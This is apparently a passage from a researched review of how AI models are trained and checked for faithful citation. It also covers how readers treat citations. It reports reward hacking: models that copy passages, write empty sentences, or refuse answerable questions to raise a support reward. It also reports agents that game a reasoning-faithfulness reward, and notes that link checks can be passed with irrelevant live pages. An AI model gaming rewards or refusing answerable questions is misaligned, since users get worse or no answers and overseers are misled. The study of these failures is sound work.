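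It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the citation reward. Shao and colleagues switched it off after 650 training steps because it had levelled off and its many calls to the judging model slowed training. In a side experiment, they continued training from step 650 to step 1,300 with and without the reward. The benchmark score, half of which is citation quality, was 86.4 with it and 86.7 without it. But the main run went on much longer, and they switched the reward back on at step 3,350 because citation quality had dropped. A model can apparently keep citing well for a while without the reward and then get worse.

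Shao and colleagues also used the model on 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants. When only a source's title was available, the judge checking the citations was instructed to accept the claim if the title suggested that the paper was relevant. This was lenient, because a title can't show whether a paper supports a claim. A reader who checks only the title makes the same mistake.

The paper also mentions that a model might copy retrieved text word for word to raise its citation precision. The system can then add a rule against copying to the checklist. A later study examined what happens when nothing prevents this copying.

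### How a support reward teaches copying

In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models from the Qwen and Llama families to answer questions from supplied passages. They prompted the models to answer in their own words and without citation markers, so the results concern whether the passages support the answers, not whether a model attaches each citation to the right sentence.

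A sentence counts as copied if at least half of its words fall within word-for-word matches of five or more words with the passages. All other sentences count as "authored". On one set of questions, the checker rejected 15.3% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B authored and 4.2% of those it copied. People who labelled a separate collection of answers by hand found errors in 12.2% of authored sentences and 1.9% of copied ones, so the gap is not just a quirk of the checker.

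This gap makes copying profitable. If *a* is the share of authored sentences that the checker accepts, *c* the share of copied ones, and *ρ* the share of sentences that are copied, then

reward = *a* + *ρ*(*c* − *a*)

For Qwen3.5-9B, an answer with no copying would average 84.7% (*a*), a half-copied answer about 90%, and a fully copied answer 95.8% (*c*). The reward rises as the model copies more, even though the model has become no better at describing a source in its own words.

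Training followed the formula. The table shows Qwen3.5-9B before and after training on the support reward, alone and with two common safeguards. "Copied text" is the share of words inside word-for-word matches, and "correct answers" is the share of expected short answers that appear in the text. "Empty sentences" is the share of accepted authored sentences that the checker also accepts from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

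| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support reward alone | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Training with the support reward alone brought the score close to the maximum but made the answers much worse. They shrank from 74 words to 14, copying nearly doubled, and 81% of them contained no authored sentence. Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, hardly copied and instead wrote sentences such as "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its reward was 99.8, but its output contained only 0.5% of the expected answers.

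### Penalties that moved the problem

A KL penalty lowers the reward as the model's word choices drift from those it made before training. The penalty kept copying at its original level, but the answers became shorter and less informative, and the model refused more than twice as many questions.

A copy penalty lowers the reward in proportion to the share of copied text. Pham and colleagues set it just high enough that a copied sentence would earn no more than one the model wrote itself. Copying fell to 11.8%, but the model refused 64.5% of the questions. Refusals contain no copied text, and the checker seems to have accepted most of them as supported, since the share of empty sentences rose along with them. Across all the models and question sets, 47% of the copy-penalty models' refusals were to questions that the passages answered at least in part. One model declined to explain what Linux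 is, although one of its passages contained the words "Linux is an operating system".

The researchers tried only one strength for each penalty, but they argue mathematically that better tuning would not have solved the problem. A KL penalty of any strength still leaves the model favouring whatever raises the reward, so a stronger one reduces the hacking only by also reducing the gain in reward. A stronger copy penalty would push the model even further from the passages. The argument is sound, but it doesn't rule out a strength at which the side effects are small enough to accept.

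Copying can make a model's writing more accurate, but advocacy can't consist of quotations alone. GopherCite's quotations were a strength because they let readers see exactly what the source said. Pham and colleagues concede that the plain support reward works for anyone who wants quotations, and they mention another group that trains models to copy more so that they invent less. An unmarked copied sentence in an op-ed is plagiarism, but it is usually accurate. The stronger objection is that a policy brief has to compare sources, connect them to a proposal and recommend something, in sentences that no source contains. A reward that mostly increases copying leaves those sentences as unreliable as they were.

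### Credit for authored sentences

The method that Pham and colleagues propose gives credit to each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

- The copy test requires that less than half of the sentence is copied.
- The vacuity test requires that the checker would not accept the sentence from the question alone, which excludes sentences like "A song was released."
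- The support test requires that the checker accepts the sentence from the passages.

A sentence that fails any of these tests earns zero. Otherwise, its credit depends on how confident the checker is. If *p* is the probability that the checker gives to "supported", and *k* is the threshold for passing, then

credit = max(0, 1 − ln *p* / ln *k*)

The threshold in the study was 0.5. A sentence that the checker rates 80% likely to be supported earns 1 − ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.68. A sentence rated 60% earns 0.26, one rated 95% earns 0.93, and one rated 50% or below earns nothing. A pass mark would give the same credit to a sentence at 51% as to one at 99%, so training would not favor the safer wording. When the researchers replaced the graded credit with a pass mark, the error rate rose on all five sets of questions.

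The other change is to compare individual sentences instead of whole answers. In the Harbour Street example, suppose the checker gives 0.8 to each of the four accurate sentences written in the model's own words. Each of these receives a reward of 0.68, and the copied sentence and the false one receive zero. The average over all six is 0.45. The four good sentences each have an advantage of +0.71, whichever draft they are in, and the other two each have −1.41. The false sentence in Draft 2 no longer lowers the advantage of the two good ones beside it, and the good sentences in Draft 1 no longer raise the advantage of the copied one.

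GRPO's comparison of whole answers barely distinguishes copied sentences from good ones. Pham and colleagues applied it to answers from the untrained models. Among the sentences whose likelihood it would have changed, it would have raised the likelihood of 72% of the copied ones, 59% of the empty ones, and 76% of the supported ones that the model had properly authored.

### What improved, and by how much

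The researchers tested the four models on five sets of questions, three of which were not used in training. Across the 20 combinations of model and question set, authored-sentence credit lowered the error rate of authored sentences by a median of 38% compared with the untrained model, and raised the number of supported authored sentences per answer by a median of 46%. Models trained with it copied less, wrote fewer empty sentences and refused less often in all 20 combinations.

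The three rival methods lowered the error rate nearly as much, by 31% to 36% at the median. But they nearly always did so by copying more, writing less, writing emptier sentences or refusing. Only five of their 60 results were free of these shortcuts.

The number of unsupported authored sentences per answer fell in 16 of the 20 cases, and the rise in the other four was not statistically significant. This count matters because the models trained with authored-sentence credit wrote more sentences of their own, so they could have made more errors even at a lower error rate.

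The 38% reduction was measured by a model acting as judge, which counted a sentence as wrong only when it was almost certain. Two people also labelled sentences from Llama-3.1-8B without knowing which version had written them. They found 33.2% of the original model's authored sentences unsupported, compared with 24.8% after training, a reduction of about a quarter. For the same model and question set, the judging model had found a reduction of 38%, from 27.9% to 17.4%. The people labelled only one sentence from each version on each of 250 questions, so their figures are rougher, but they suggest that the true improvement may be smaller than 38%.

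One of the paper's examples shows an error that the training can remove. Asked about the tax on lottery winnings in California, the original model wrote that California does not tax them. According to the passage, the state exempts only California Lottery winnings and taxes winnings from other jurisdictions. The original model mentioned this in its next sentence, but the judging model still marked the first sentence as unsupported. After training with authored-sentence credit, the model put the rule and the exception in the same sentence. The versions trained with a KL penalty and with a copy penalty both replied that the passages did not contain the answer.

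Models trained with this method almost stopped refusing to answer, because a refusal earns no credit. For Qwen3.5-9B, refusals fell from 4.9% to 0.2%. Some of the original refusals had been right, because the passages didn't contain the answer, and on those questions a judging model usually rated the refusal above the new answer. This matters for advocacy because an advocate may ask for evidence that doesn't exist, and the model should then refuse.

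The copy test also checks only for matching words, so a model can pass it by lightly rephrasing the source. The researchers checked for this and found fewer near-copies than before training in 17 of the 20 cases. The advantage over rival methods is less certain because most of those methods' results come from a single training run. All the models had 9 billion parameters or fewer, so nobody yet knows whether the advantage holds for the much larger models people use to draft articles.

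### Rewards for the right paper and for honest reasoning

Two other studies trained models with rewards for something close to faithful citation. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to fill in missing citations. The model was given a sentence from a published computer-science paper with its citation removed, and it searched a scholarly database for the missing source. The reward was 1 if it chose the paper originally cited and 0 otherwise. With only 350 training examples, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 59.8%. Most of the gain came from better searching. The right paper appeared in the results 68% of the time, up from 59% before training, while the model became only slightly better at recognizing it there.

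The model can choose only papers that its search returned, so it can't invent one. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the chosen paper supports the sentence. If the original author cited the wrong paper, the reward teaches the model to repeat the mistake. The model also gets no reward for choosing a different paper that supports the sentence equally well. Choi and colleagues acknowledge these limits and treat checking for support as a separate step.

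This task is risky for advocacy because the model has to find a source for a sentence that is already written, which is how post-rationalized citations come about. Every sentence in the training data had a citation, so training never rewarded the model for concluding that no paper fits.

In the planting test described earlier, search agents that had learned only from correct answers were mostly no harder to mislead than the model they started from. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried to improve one of those agents, Search-R1. Their method, VERITAS, still gives most of the reward for a correct short answer. It adds a small reward when the agent's written reasoning follows from the text it has just retrieved, and another when its final answer appears in that reasoning.

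The best version used only the reward for following the retrieved text. The share of reasoning steps that followed the text rose from 61% to 70%, averaged over seven sets of questions. Correct answers rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. The improvement in reasoning deserves some caution because the model that measured it also gave the reward during training. Before training began, though, that model agreed with a human on 91 of 100 examples.

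The new reward worked better when Zhou and colleagues introduced it after the agent had trained for a while on correct answers alone. When they applied it from the start, the agent's reasoning followed the retrieved text even more often, 77% of the time, but correct answers stayed at 43.3%. They concluded that the agent was hacking the reward. They also tested an existing version of Search-R1 that had received an extra reward for correct formatting. It answered slightly more questions correctly than the ordinary version, but its reasoning followed the retrieved text only 36% of the time, often because it searched again without discussing what it had found.

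VERITAS covers short answers without citations. An agent that reasons from its sources may also cite them more faithfully, but the study did not test this.

### What these rewards would miss in advocacy

Suppose a developer used authored-sentence credit to train a model that writes briefs like the one about cycle lanes. "Protected cycle lanes increase shop takings" would get no credit if the checker noticed the problem. The model would get credit for "Shops on Harbour Street took 6% more money over the lane's first year." This sentence is in the model's own words, it says more than the question does, and the traders' survey supports it, so it passes all three tests even though it doesn't mention that the street was repaved.

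This sentence would also get full marks under DR Tulu's citation reward. Adding a sentence about the repaving could earn separate credit, but omitting it carries no penalty, because both rewards score each claim separately. They discourage a model from claiming more than its source supports, but not from leaving out context.

DR Tulu's checklists could do better here, since they apply to the whole answer. The instructions for writing them include a sample fault that fits the original sentence: "Conflates correlation with causation when interpreting data or making recommendations". A checklist could also require the answer to mention the repaving. But training compares answers to the same question, so it can't correct a fault that all of them share. When all the sampled answers score the same on a newly added checklist item, the system deletes the item. If a user asks for the case in favour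 of cycle lanes, every draft may leave out the repaving, and training then won't correct the omission.

One-sided selection is even harder to catch, because these rewards, like the citation scores in the cycle-lane example, don't fall when a text leaves out opposing evidence. The impact statement in *DR Tulu* lists selective citation among the harms that research agents may amplify. Developers could reward a text for keeping the limits that each cited source puts on its own findings, which none of these four studies tried. An advocate can keep those limits without arguing the other side's case. This would be more useful than rewarding a text for presenting both sides, using a test like the one in the audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, because that reward would penalize op-eds for taking a side.

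A developer of advocacy tools might also want to reward persuasiveness, which doesn't always conflict with faithful citation. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, training for persuasion made claims slightly less accurate, but the errors didn't seem to be the reason the text was persuasive. Authored-sentence credit made models write more supported sentences, so it might help an honest advocate. The two aims conflict more over caveats and careful wording, which probably make a text less persuasive.

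DR Tulu's formula would give only weak protection against overstatement. A brief might have five cited claims, four of them fully supported and one an overstatement that the judge classes as partly supported. If all the citations resolve, the average F1 is 0.93 and the citation reward is 0.96, so correcting the overstatement would add only 0.04. If persuasiveness counted equally and the overstatement raised that score by 0.05, training would favour the overstatement. The penalty is even smaller in a longer report. DR Tulu's reports on scientific literature averaged about 36 citations, and one overstatement among 36 claims would lower the citation reward by less than 0.006. The formula also gives every claim the same weight, but a policy brief often depends on one or two, which an advocate has most reason to overstate.

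## Checking citations by machine

Models still produce some bad citations after training, so someone has to check the finished text. The checkers that supply rewards during training can do part of this work, whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Researchers have tested them on answers to questions, research reports and scientific papers, but none of the tests below used op-eds, policy briefs or legal filings.

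### Does the source exist?

The easiest test is to have a program request each cited web address and note whether a page comes back, which requires no judgement about meaning. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, published in April 2026, applied this test to addresses cited by ten models and agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Depending on the model, the request failed or returned an error for 5% to 18% of the addresses.

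A dead link may be one that the model invented or one that has expired. To tell the two apart, the researchers looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They counted a link as expired if the archive held a copy from any date, and as invented if it didn't. By that rule, 3% to 13% of all the links were invented. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent had the highest rate, 13.3%. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5%, and most of its dead links were to real pages that had gone offline.

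The researchers call these rates lower bounds, but that is doubtful because the archive misses many real pages, and when one of those goes offline, the rule counts it as invented. The researchers also left out pages that block automated visitors, but a check with a full browser found 99.7% of those pages live, so few of them can be inventions.

They also released urlhealth, an 83-line tool that lets a model test its own links and replace the bad ones. In a trial on 435 questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper's table still lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as probably invented, perhaps because the table includes links the model tried and then dropped. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, ran the tool but kept proposing links that had already failed.

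The trial measured only whether links worked. A model can pass by swapping a dead link for any live page on the subject, even one that doesn't support the claim. That error would be harder to catch than a dead link because readers would have to read the source to notice it.

### From a sentence to a passage

For the rest of an automatic check, a program splits the text into claims, pairs each claim with its citation, fetches the cited page, finds the relevant passage, evaluates whether it supports the claim, and shows the passage to a person.

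The cycle-lane brief is easy to split into claims because each sentence makes only one. But many briefs contain sentences like "It also cut injuries there by a third", which a program can't check unless it can identify what "it" and "there" refer to. Evidence can have the same problem. *From Articles to Premises* (2026), which extracts evidence from journalists' fact-checks, reports that models connect facts to claims more easily when the evidence uses names instead of pronouns and states its implied context.

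A program can easily pair claims with their sources when the text has links or numbered notes. The program that Onweller and colleagues built does this with fixed rules and no language model, although the rules can only approximate how much of the preceding text each citation covers. A program can pair almost nothing when a bibliography has no links or note numbers.

Fetching often fails on academic papers. In a second part of the web-address study, with three models, servers refused automated requests for 6.6% to 17.0% of the addresses, most of which belonged to academic publishers. Even in the urlhealth trial, 10% to 20% of addresses were marked "unknown" because of paywalls, timeouts and similar problems. A checker should report such citations as unchecked, since calling them unsupported would blame the writer for an access problem. Pages can also change after the writer has read them,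 so an archived copy from around the time of writing, if one exists, is better evidence than the live page.

Software that extracts text from scanned documents can garble a table or miss a stamp. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AtomCite*, gave checkers either the extracted text of a cited page or both the text and an image of the page. Their full system, with the image, judged 93% to 94% of 928 test citations correctly. With the text alone, it judged 84% to 91% correctly, depending on the model and the extraction software.

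Next, the program has to find the right passage. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* that checking only the beginning of the source raises the apparent rate of unsupported citations severalfold. Their program moves a window through the whole passage instead. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that a similarity search for "treatment X reduces symptom Y" finds papers that mention both X and Y, including papers showing that the treatment doesn't work. Goo and colleagues also found that passages contradicting a scientific claim shared about as many words with it as passages supporting it.

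A checker can misjudge a claim even when it has the right passage. When a claim needs two sources, like the earlier sentence about cycle trips and injuries, a checker that takes one source at a time will reject both citations. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) therefore has a model judge the sources together and then separately. The best model reached an F1 score of 73.1 out of 100 against human labels, so the problem is only partly solved. A checker can also misjudge numbers that the source gives in another form, as with the Covid-19 survival rate that CITETRACE counted as fabricated. And if the passage stops after the 6% rise in takings on Harbour Street, the checker can't account for the repaving mentioned in the next sentence.

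Finally, the program must act on the result. Qian and colleagues' system keeps a supported citation, corrects the page number if a nearby page supports the claim, and otherwise removes the claim. When the evidence conflicts, it keeps the claim and flags it. On a test set in which only 34% of citations were accurate, this raised accuracy to between 87% and 90% and kept about 92% of the correct claims. Goo and colleagues' program never deletes anything. It looks for a better passage among the documents the writer already had, and if it finds none, it marks the citation as unverified for a person to review. In real output, most flagged claims had no better passage. Moving a citation to a better passage helps the reader, but it is post-rationalization, because the writer did not use that passage.

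### Entailment models and language-model judges

Most automated citation checks use one of two kinds of model. An entailment model takes a passage and a claim and returns the probability that the claim follows from the passage. It is usually a fairly small model trained on pairs of texts that people have labelled. It takes little compute to run but gives no reasons. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude, that receives the claim, the source and written instructions. It can explain its verdict, and the instructions can specify how to treat rounding or partial support.

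Li, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *AttributionBench*, tested both kinds of checker on claims from seven earlier datasets, half of them supported by their evidence. The benchmark scores only the checkers, not the systems that wrote the claims. GPT-3.5 reached a macro-F1 (an average of the scores for supported and unsupported claims) of around 80% after extra training on the benchmark's own examples. Larger models without this training did no better. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, scored 73% on one group of datasets and 79% on the other, about the same as an older entailment model with 11 billion parameters. When it did not write out its reasoning, GPT-4 accepted about two thirds of the unsupported claims on questions written by experts.

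The researchers also went through more than 300 of GPT-3.5's errors. In about two thirds, the model overlooked a detail such as a number, or failed to summarize or to draw an inference that people make easily. Another 27%, which a better model would not fix, arose because the human labellers saw the whole web page while the model received only an extract.

Scores on this benchmark don't seem to have risen much. In September 2026, Qian and colleagues reported 70.2% on 500 of its items under strict scoring and 77.0% under lenient scoring, although they had designed their system for scanned documents. Incorrect labels may be part of the problem. An automatic rule had marked 2,468 citations as wrong. When Qian and colleagues had people review the disputed ones, 450 turned out to be sound, so a checker that correctly accepted them would have lost marks.

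Newer AI judges catch most planted errors but reject many good citations. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) built an artificial report on 25 varied subjects and altered about 60% of its claims. Some alterations changed a date or a number, and others exaggerated a finding or stretched it too far. Eight judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, rejected about 86% of the subtlest alterations and nearly all the reversed claims, but they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the citations that did support their claims. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, yet the differences in their overall scores for support could have been due to chance.

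All 624 claim-source pairs came from this single report, and planted errors may be easier to catch than the ones a model makes when it writes. Leung and colleagues reused the method of an earlier audit by Onweller and colleagues. If the judge in that audit was as strict as these judges, some of the citations it rejected were sound.

### How far to trust a flag

Suppose a brief has 100 citations, 30 of them distorted. A checker catches 80% of the distorted ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It raises 24 correct flags and 7 false ones, 31 in all, and misses 6 distorted citations. An editor who looks up every flagged source will find a real problem about three times in four. Among the 69 unflagged citations, about one in twelve is still distorted, compared with three in ten in the whole brief.

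The share of correct flags depends heavily on how many citations are distorted. If only 5 of the 100 were distorted, the same checker would catch 4 and wrongly flag 9 or 10, so fewer than a third of its flags would be correct.

Real checkers' rates can differ greatly from these invented ones. Goo and colleagues tested five checkers on 208 scientific claims that people had labelled. The table applies the rates of three of those checkers to the brief with 30 distorted citations.

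| Checker | Distorted, caught | Distorted, missed | Sound, wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 24 | 6 | 7 | 77% |
| AttrScore-3B (small model trained to check citations) | 16 | 14 | 7 | 70% |
| GPT-4o (language-model judge) | 28 | 2 | 38 | 42% |
| DeBERTa-NLI (entailment model) | 29 | 1 | 53 | 36% |

The entailment model catches nearly every misrepresented source because it flags four fifths of the brief. An editor with time to look up every source might accept that, but the model would save little work.

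Most of the difference comes from the score each checker requires before it counts a claim as supported. When Goo and colleagues compared the three checkers' underlying scores, each checker scored a supported claim above an unsupported one 87% to 90% of the time. Yet for the same set of AI-written answers, the checkers' rates of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% to about 18%. They also disagreed about which citations were bad. Of the citations that one checker flagged, another accepted 60% to 80%. A published error rate therefore means little without the checker's name and settings.

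Since the bar matters so much, Goo and colleagues propose setting it from human labels. Take *n* citations that people have found to be unsupported, have the checker score each one, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. To catch at least a share 1 − *α* of bad citations, flag everything that scores no higher than the *k*-th score, where

*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up

With 99 labelled citations and a target of 90%, *k* is 90, so the bar is the 90th lowest score. A new bad citation is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of scoring at or below the bar.

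The guarantee holds only if the new bad citations resemble the labelled ones. Goo and colleagues set the threshold using passages that did not answer the question, most of which were easy to reject. The same threshold caught 37%, instead of 90%, of human-labelled claims whose cited passage was on the right topic but didn't support them. Most misrepresented sources in advocacy are of this harder kind. A newsroom or campaign that wanted the guarantee would have to label bad citations from its own drafts and accept more false alarms.

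### Finding the paper that an author cited

CiteME instead tests whether a system can find the paper that an author cited. The benchmark has 130 excerpts from computer-science papers, each with one citation missing. In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) built an agent for this task that can search inside papers and request the text around the excerpt. With the model DeepSeek-R1, the agent found the right paper 68.1% of the time, compared with 69.2% for people.

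That near-tie does not mean machines judge support as well as people do, because a system passes by matching the paper the author cited, whether or not that paper supports the sentence. The ATTRICITE reward works the same way. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to judge directly whether a paper was the right citation for an excerpt. It never accepted a wrong paper, but it accepted only 16% to 17% of the right ones when given their abstracts and 36% to 38% when given the full text.

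In their later work on ATTRICITE, a similar test on papers published in 2025, Choi and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 4 31B identified the original citation 72.0% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 63.7%. These scores can't be compared with the 69.2% for people on CiteME, because the newer test kept only excerpts whose missing paper appeared in a search using the excerpt's own words. Searching for the first eight significant words and taking the top result was right 35% of the time.

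This kind of search helps an editor most after a checker has flagged a citation. It may find the study the writer had in mind, and someone can then read it to see whether it supports the sentence.

### Grading overstatement

Overstatement comes in degrees, so a checker that can only answer yes or no is poorly suited to detecting it. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) scores each claim from 0, when its wording matches the evidence, to 1, when it is clearly overstated. The data cover 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers. A panel of eight language models picked out the claims, gathered evidence from the rest of each paper, and scored how far each claim went beyond that evidence. When the models rescored the claims with access to the papers' peer reviews, the average score rose by 0.028.

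The researchers tested how wording affects the scores by rewriting one claim several ways and leaving the evidence unchanged. The paper reported experiments in which a model's internal representations of sentences moved toward a central point during training. A version of the claim that used the words "formally prove" scored 0.85, because the paper contained no proof. A version that described the movement as "one of several dynamics" scored 0.1.

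There is little evidence that people would give scores similar to the automatic ones. Two evaluators rated 30 claims on a five-point scale, and their agreement with the automatic scores was 0.62, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The researchers also trained a small model on the data, which raised its agreement with the panel's average scores from 0.32 to 0.58 on a similar scale. A small model can therefore learn to imitate the panel, but this is useful only if the panel is right.

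RIGOURATE compares a paper's claims with the paper's own results, not with the sources it cites. An editor could give it a sentence from a brief and the cited study as evidence, but James and colleagues did not test this. Their approach does address a problem that ordinary citation checks miss. A brief that accurately repeats a study's abstract will pass such a check even if the abstract exaggerates the study's results.

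### Citing the exact words

Citations are easier to check when the writer quotes the passage being cited. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, had models follow each claim with the name of a document and a word-for-word extract from it. A plain text search can confirm, without any judgement, that the extract appears in the document. A person can then compare the claim with the extract instead of searching a sixty-page report.

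The researchers tried three ways of getting the extracts from two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. In the first, they just asked the model for the extracts. In the second, software kept the model from putting anything in an extract that was not in the document. In the third, the model wrote freely, and a program replaced any inexact extract with the closest matching passage.

The table gives Qwen3-8B's F1 scores, out of 100, for choosing the correct documents and passages on three sets of questions.

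| Questions | Method | Right document | Right passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| General (ASQA) | Asking | 33.9 | 12.8 |
| General (ASQA) | Closest match | 81.0 | 61.9 |
| Biomedical (BioASQ) | Asking | 58.1 | 6.2 |
| Biomedical (BioASQ) | Closest match | 49.3 | 24.2 |
| Expert (ExpertQA) | Asking | 56.4 | 5.6 |
| Expert (ExpertQA) | Closest match | 53.9 | 28.4 |

The model was much better at finding the right document than the right passage, with or without help. Advocacy shows the same pattern when it cites a page on the right subject for something the page doesn't say. A document's position also affected how often the model cited it. On the biomedical questions, 81.8% of citations went to the first two of the five documents provided.

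Larger models would probably choose passages better, but demanding precise citations may make the citations worse. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) found that making models cite single sentences lowered the quality of their citations, and that quality fell most for the most capable models when they had few or a moderate number of citations to make. It leaves open whether finer citations help people check, and suggests measuring how often readers reach the right verdict and how long they take. Rasheed and colleagues likewise want developers to consider the effort of an audit when they evaluate research agents. Yeginbergen and colleagues did not measure that effort.

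An exact extract can still mislead if the next sentence qualifies it, as in the Harbour Street survey. A checking tool should therefore show the sentences on either side of an extract and link to the full page.

### Why an AI detector can't check a citation

Detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero estimate from a text's wording whether a model wrote it. They don't check the text's sources, so the score would be the same whether a cited survey supported or contradicted the claim. A writer could also rephrase an AI draft until a detector rates it as human-written, without fixing any of the bad citations.

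A detector's score may help an editor decide what to check first. In the newspaper audit by Russell and colleagues, invented claims were far more common in articles labelled as AI-generated than in the others. But the researchers found no such claim in most of the AI-labelled articles, so an editor who treated the label as proof would have accused those of inventing claims too. Human writers also misreport sources often enough that a "human" label is no reason to skip the check.

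## Whether readers check citations, and what they notice

Readers of an op-ed or a policy brief rarely see a checker's verdict on its sources, so they will catch a misrepresented source only if they open it, find the relevant passage and notice that it doesn't match the claim. The studies below measured parts of this process with chatbot answers, search summaries, AI conversations and academic papers, but none used persuasive articles.

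### How often people look

Most people say they check AI output. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they did so at least some of the time. Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 regular chatbot users in the same month for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). In that survey, 947 people said they verified answers some of the time, 39 said they never did, and 14 said they always did.

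Browsing records show much less checking. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the web browsing of 900 US adults through March 2025. An AI Overview is a summary that Google places above its search results, with links to a few sources. About 18% of searches produced one, and people clicked a cited source in only about 1% of their visits to those pages. They were also less likely to click an ordinary search result when there was a summary (8% of visits, against 15% without one) and more likely to stop browsing (26% against 16%).

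The 1% figure is approximate because the researchers collected the search pages in April, after people had seen them, and recorded at most three sources per summary. They would have missed a click on a fourth source or on one that Google had since replaced. Even if the true rate were several times higher, clicking would still be rare.

People checked more often in an experiment reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025). Each of 303 participants asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers were at most three sentences long and had zero, one or five citations. Citations appeared as numbers, and the researchers counted a check when someone held the mouse over a number, which displayed the source's web address. People did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.77%).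 Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 (42.1%) checked at least one.

A web address shows which site a citation leads to, but not what is on the page. Someone could "check" every citation in this experiment without reading any of the sources.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI Systems*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) also measured how often readers hovered over and clicked references. They had 12 undergraduates use nine chat systems to answer questions such as why leaves change colour in the fall. They asked the students to judge whether each answer was accurate but gave no instructions about the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, and students often accepted answers without looking at the references, even on systems whose references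 were less accurate. Twelve students are too few to rank the systems, and people who have just been told to judge accuracy probably check more than usual.

The surveys and the records conflict less than they seem to. A person who opens one source in fifty can truthfully say that they check "sometimes". In Ding and colleagues' experiment, too, the share of people who ever checked was four times the share of answers that anyone checked. Many people also check by looking for more information online, which was the most common method in Warren and colleagues' survey, ahead of reviewing the chatbot's sources. A reader who searched for "do cycle lanes help shops" might find a good study showing that they do, but would not learn that the traders' survey in the Harbour Street brief doesn't show this.

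### What a citation does to trust

People in Ding and colleagues' experiment trusted answers with citations more than answers without them. The researchers detected no difference in trust between answers with one citation and answers with five. For some participants, they replaced the citations with random ones taken from other people's questions. Random citations earned less trust than relevant ones, but the researchers report that even random citations earned more trust than none.

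That advantage disappeared when people had checked the random citations. Those answers averaged 7.55 out of 10, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could be chance. But people chose which answers to check, and someone who already doubts an answer is more likely to look at its source. The low rating may therefore reflect earlier doubt rather than the discovery of a bad citation. Ding and colleagues treat checking as a sign of low trust.

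Their statistics also make small differences look more certain than they are. The comparison of zero, one and five citations treats about 3,000 ratings as if each came from a different person, but most people gave ten.

Even the "relevant" citations may not have supported the answers. After the chatbot had written an answer, the researchers searched Google for it and attached the top results, and nobody confirmed that those pages backed it up. The citations still made people trust the answers more.

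Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment on questions closer to advocacy. They showed 4,927 US adults AI-written answers to nine questions, most of them about policy, such as whether more gun control leads to more or less crime. Adding reference links raised both trust and willingness to share the answer. The increase was the same when the links were broken, invalid or made up as when they were valid. The links raised trust more among people with less education than among people with a degree.

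The effect varied widely by topic. Links significantly raised trust on three of the nine questions, those about inflation, civilian oversight of the police and jobs replaced by AI. They had no significant effect on the other six, which included gun control, immigration and taxes. People may already have firm views on those subjects that a link does little to change, but Li and Aral did not test this explanation.

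Links also led people to click more and spend longer on the answers, yet bad links did not reduce trust in the answers on average. Ding and colleagues did find that random citations reduced trust, perhaps because a web address about an unrelated subject is easy to recognize. A link might reassure someone who doesn't open it because, as one person interviewed by Warren and colleagues described, the AI seems to have "actually [gone] in and [done] research".

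Neither experiment tested links to real pages that are on the right subject but don't support the claim. The fake citations were off-topic, broken or nonexistent, which made them easier to spot. If people fully trusted answers with broken links, they would probably do no better with a working link to the wrong evidence.

### When skipping the check is reasonable

Readers may be sensible not to check most citations. Opening a source and finding the right passage takes several minutes, and a mistake about autumn leaves does a reader no harm. The participants in these experiments had little to lose by believing a wrong answer, so the fact that they rarely checked doesn't show that they would check as rarely when reading about a medicine or a mortgage.

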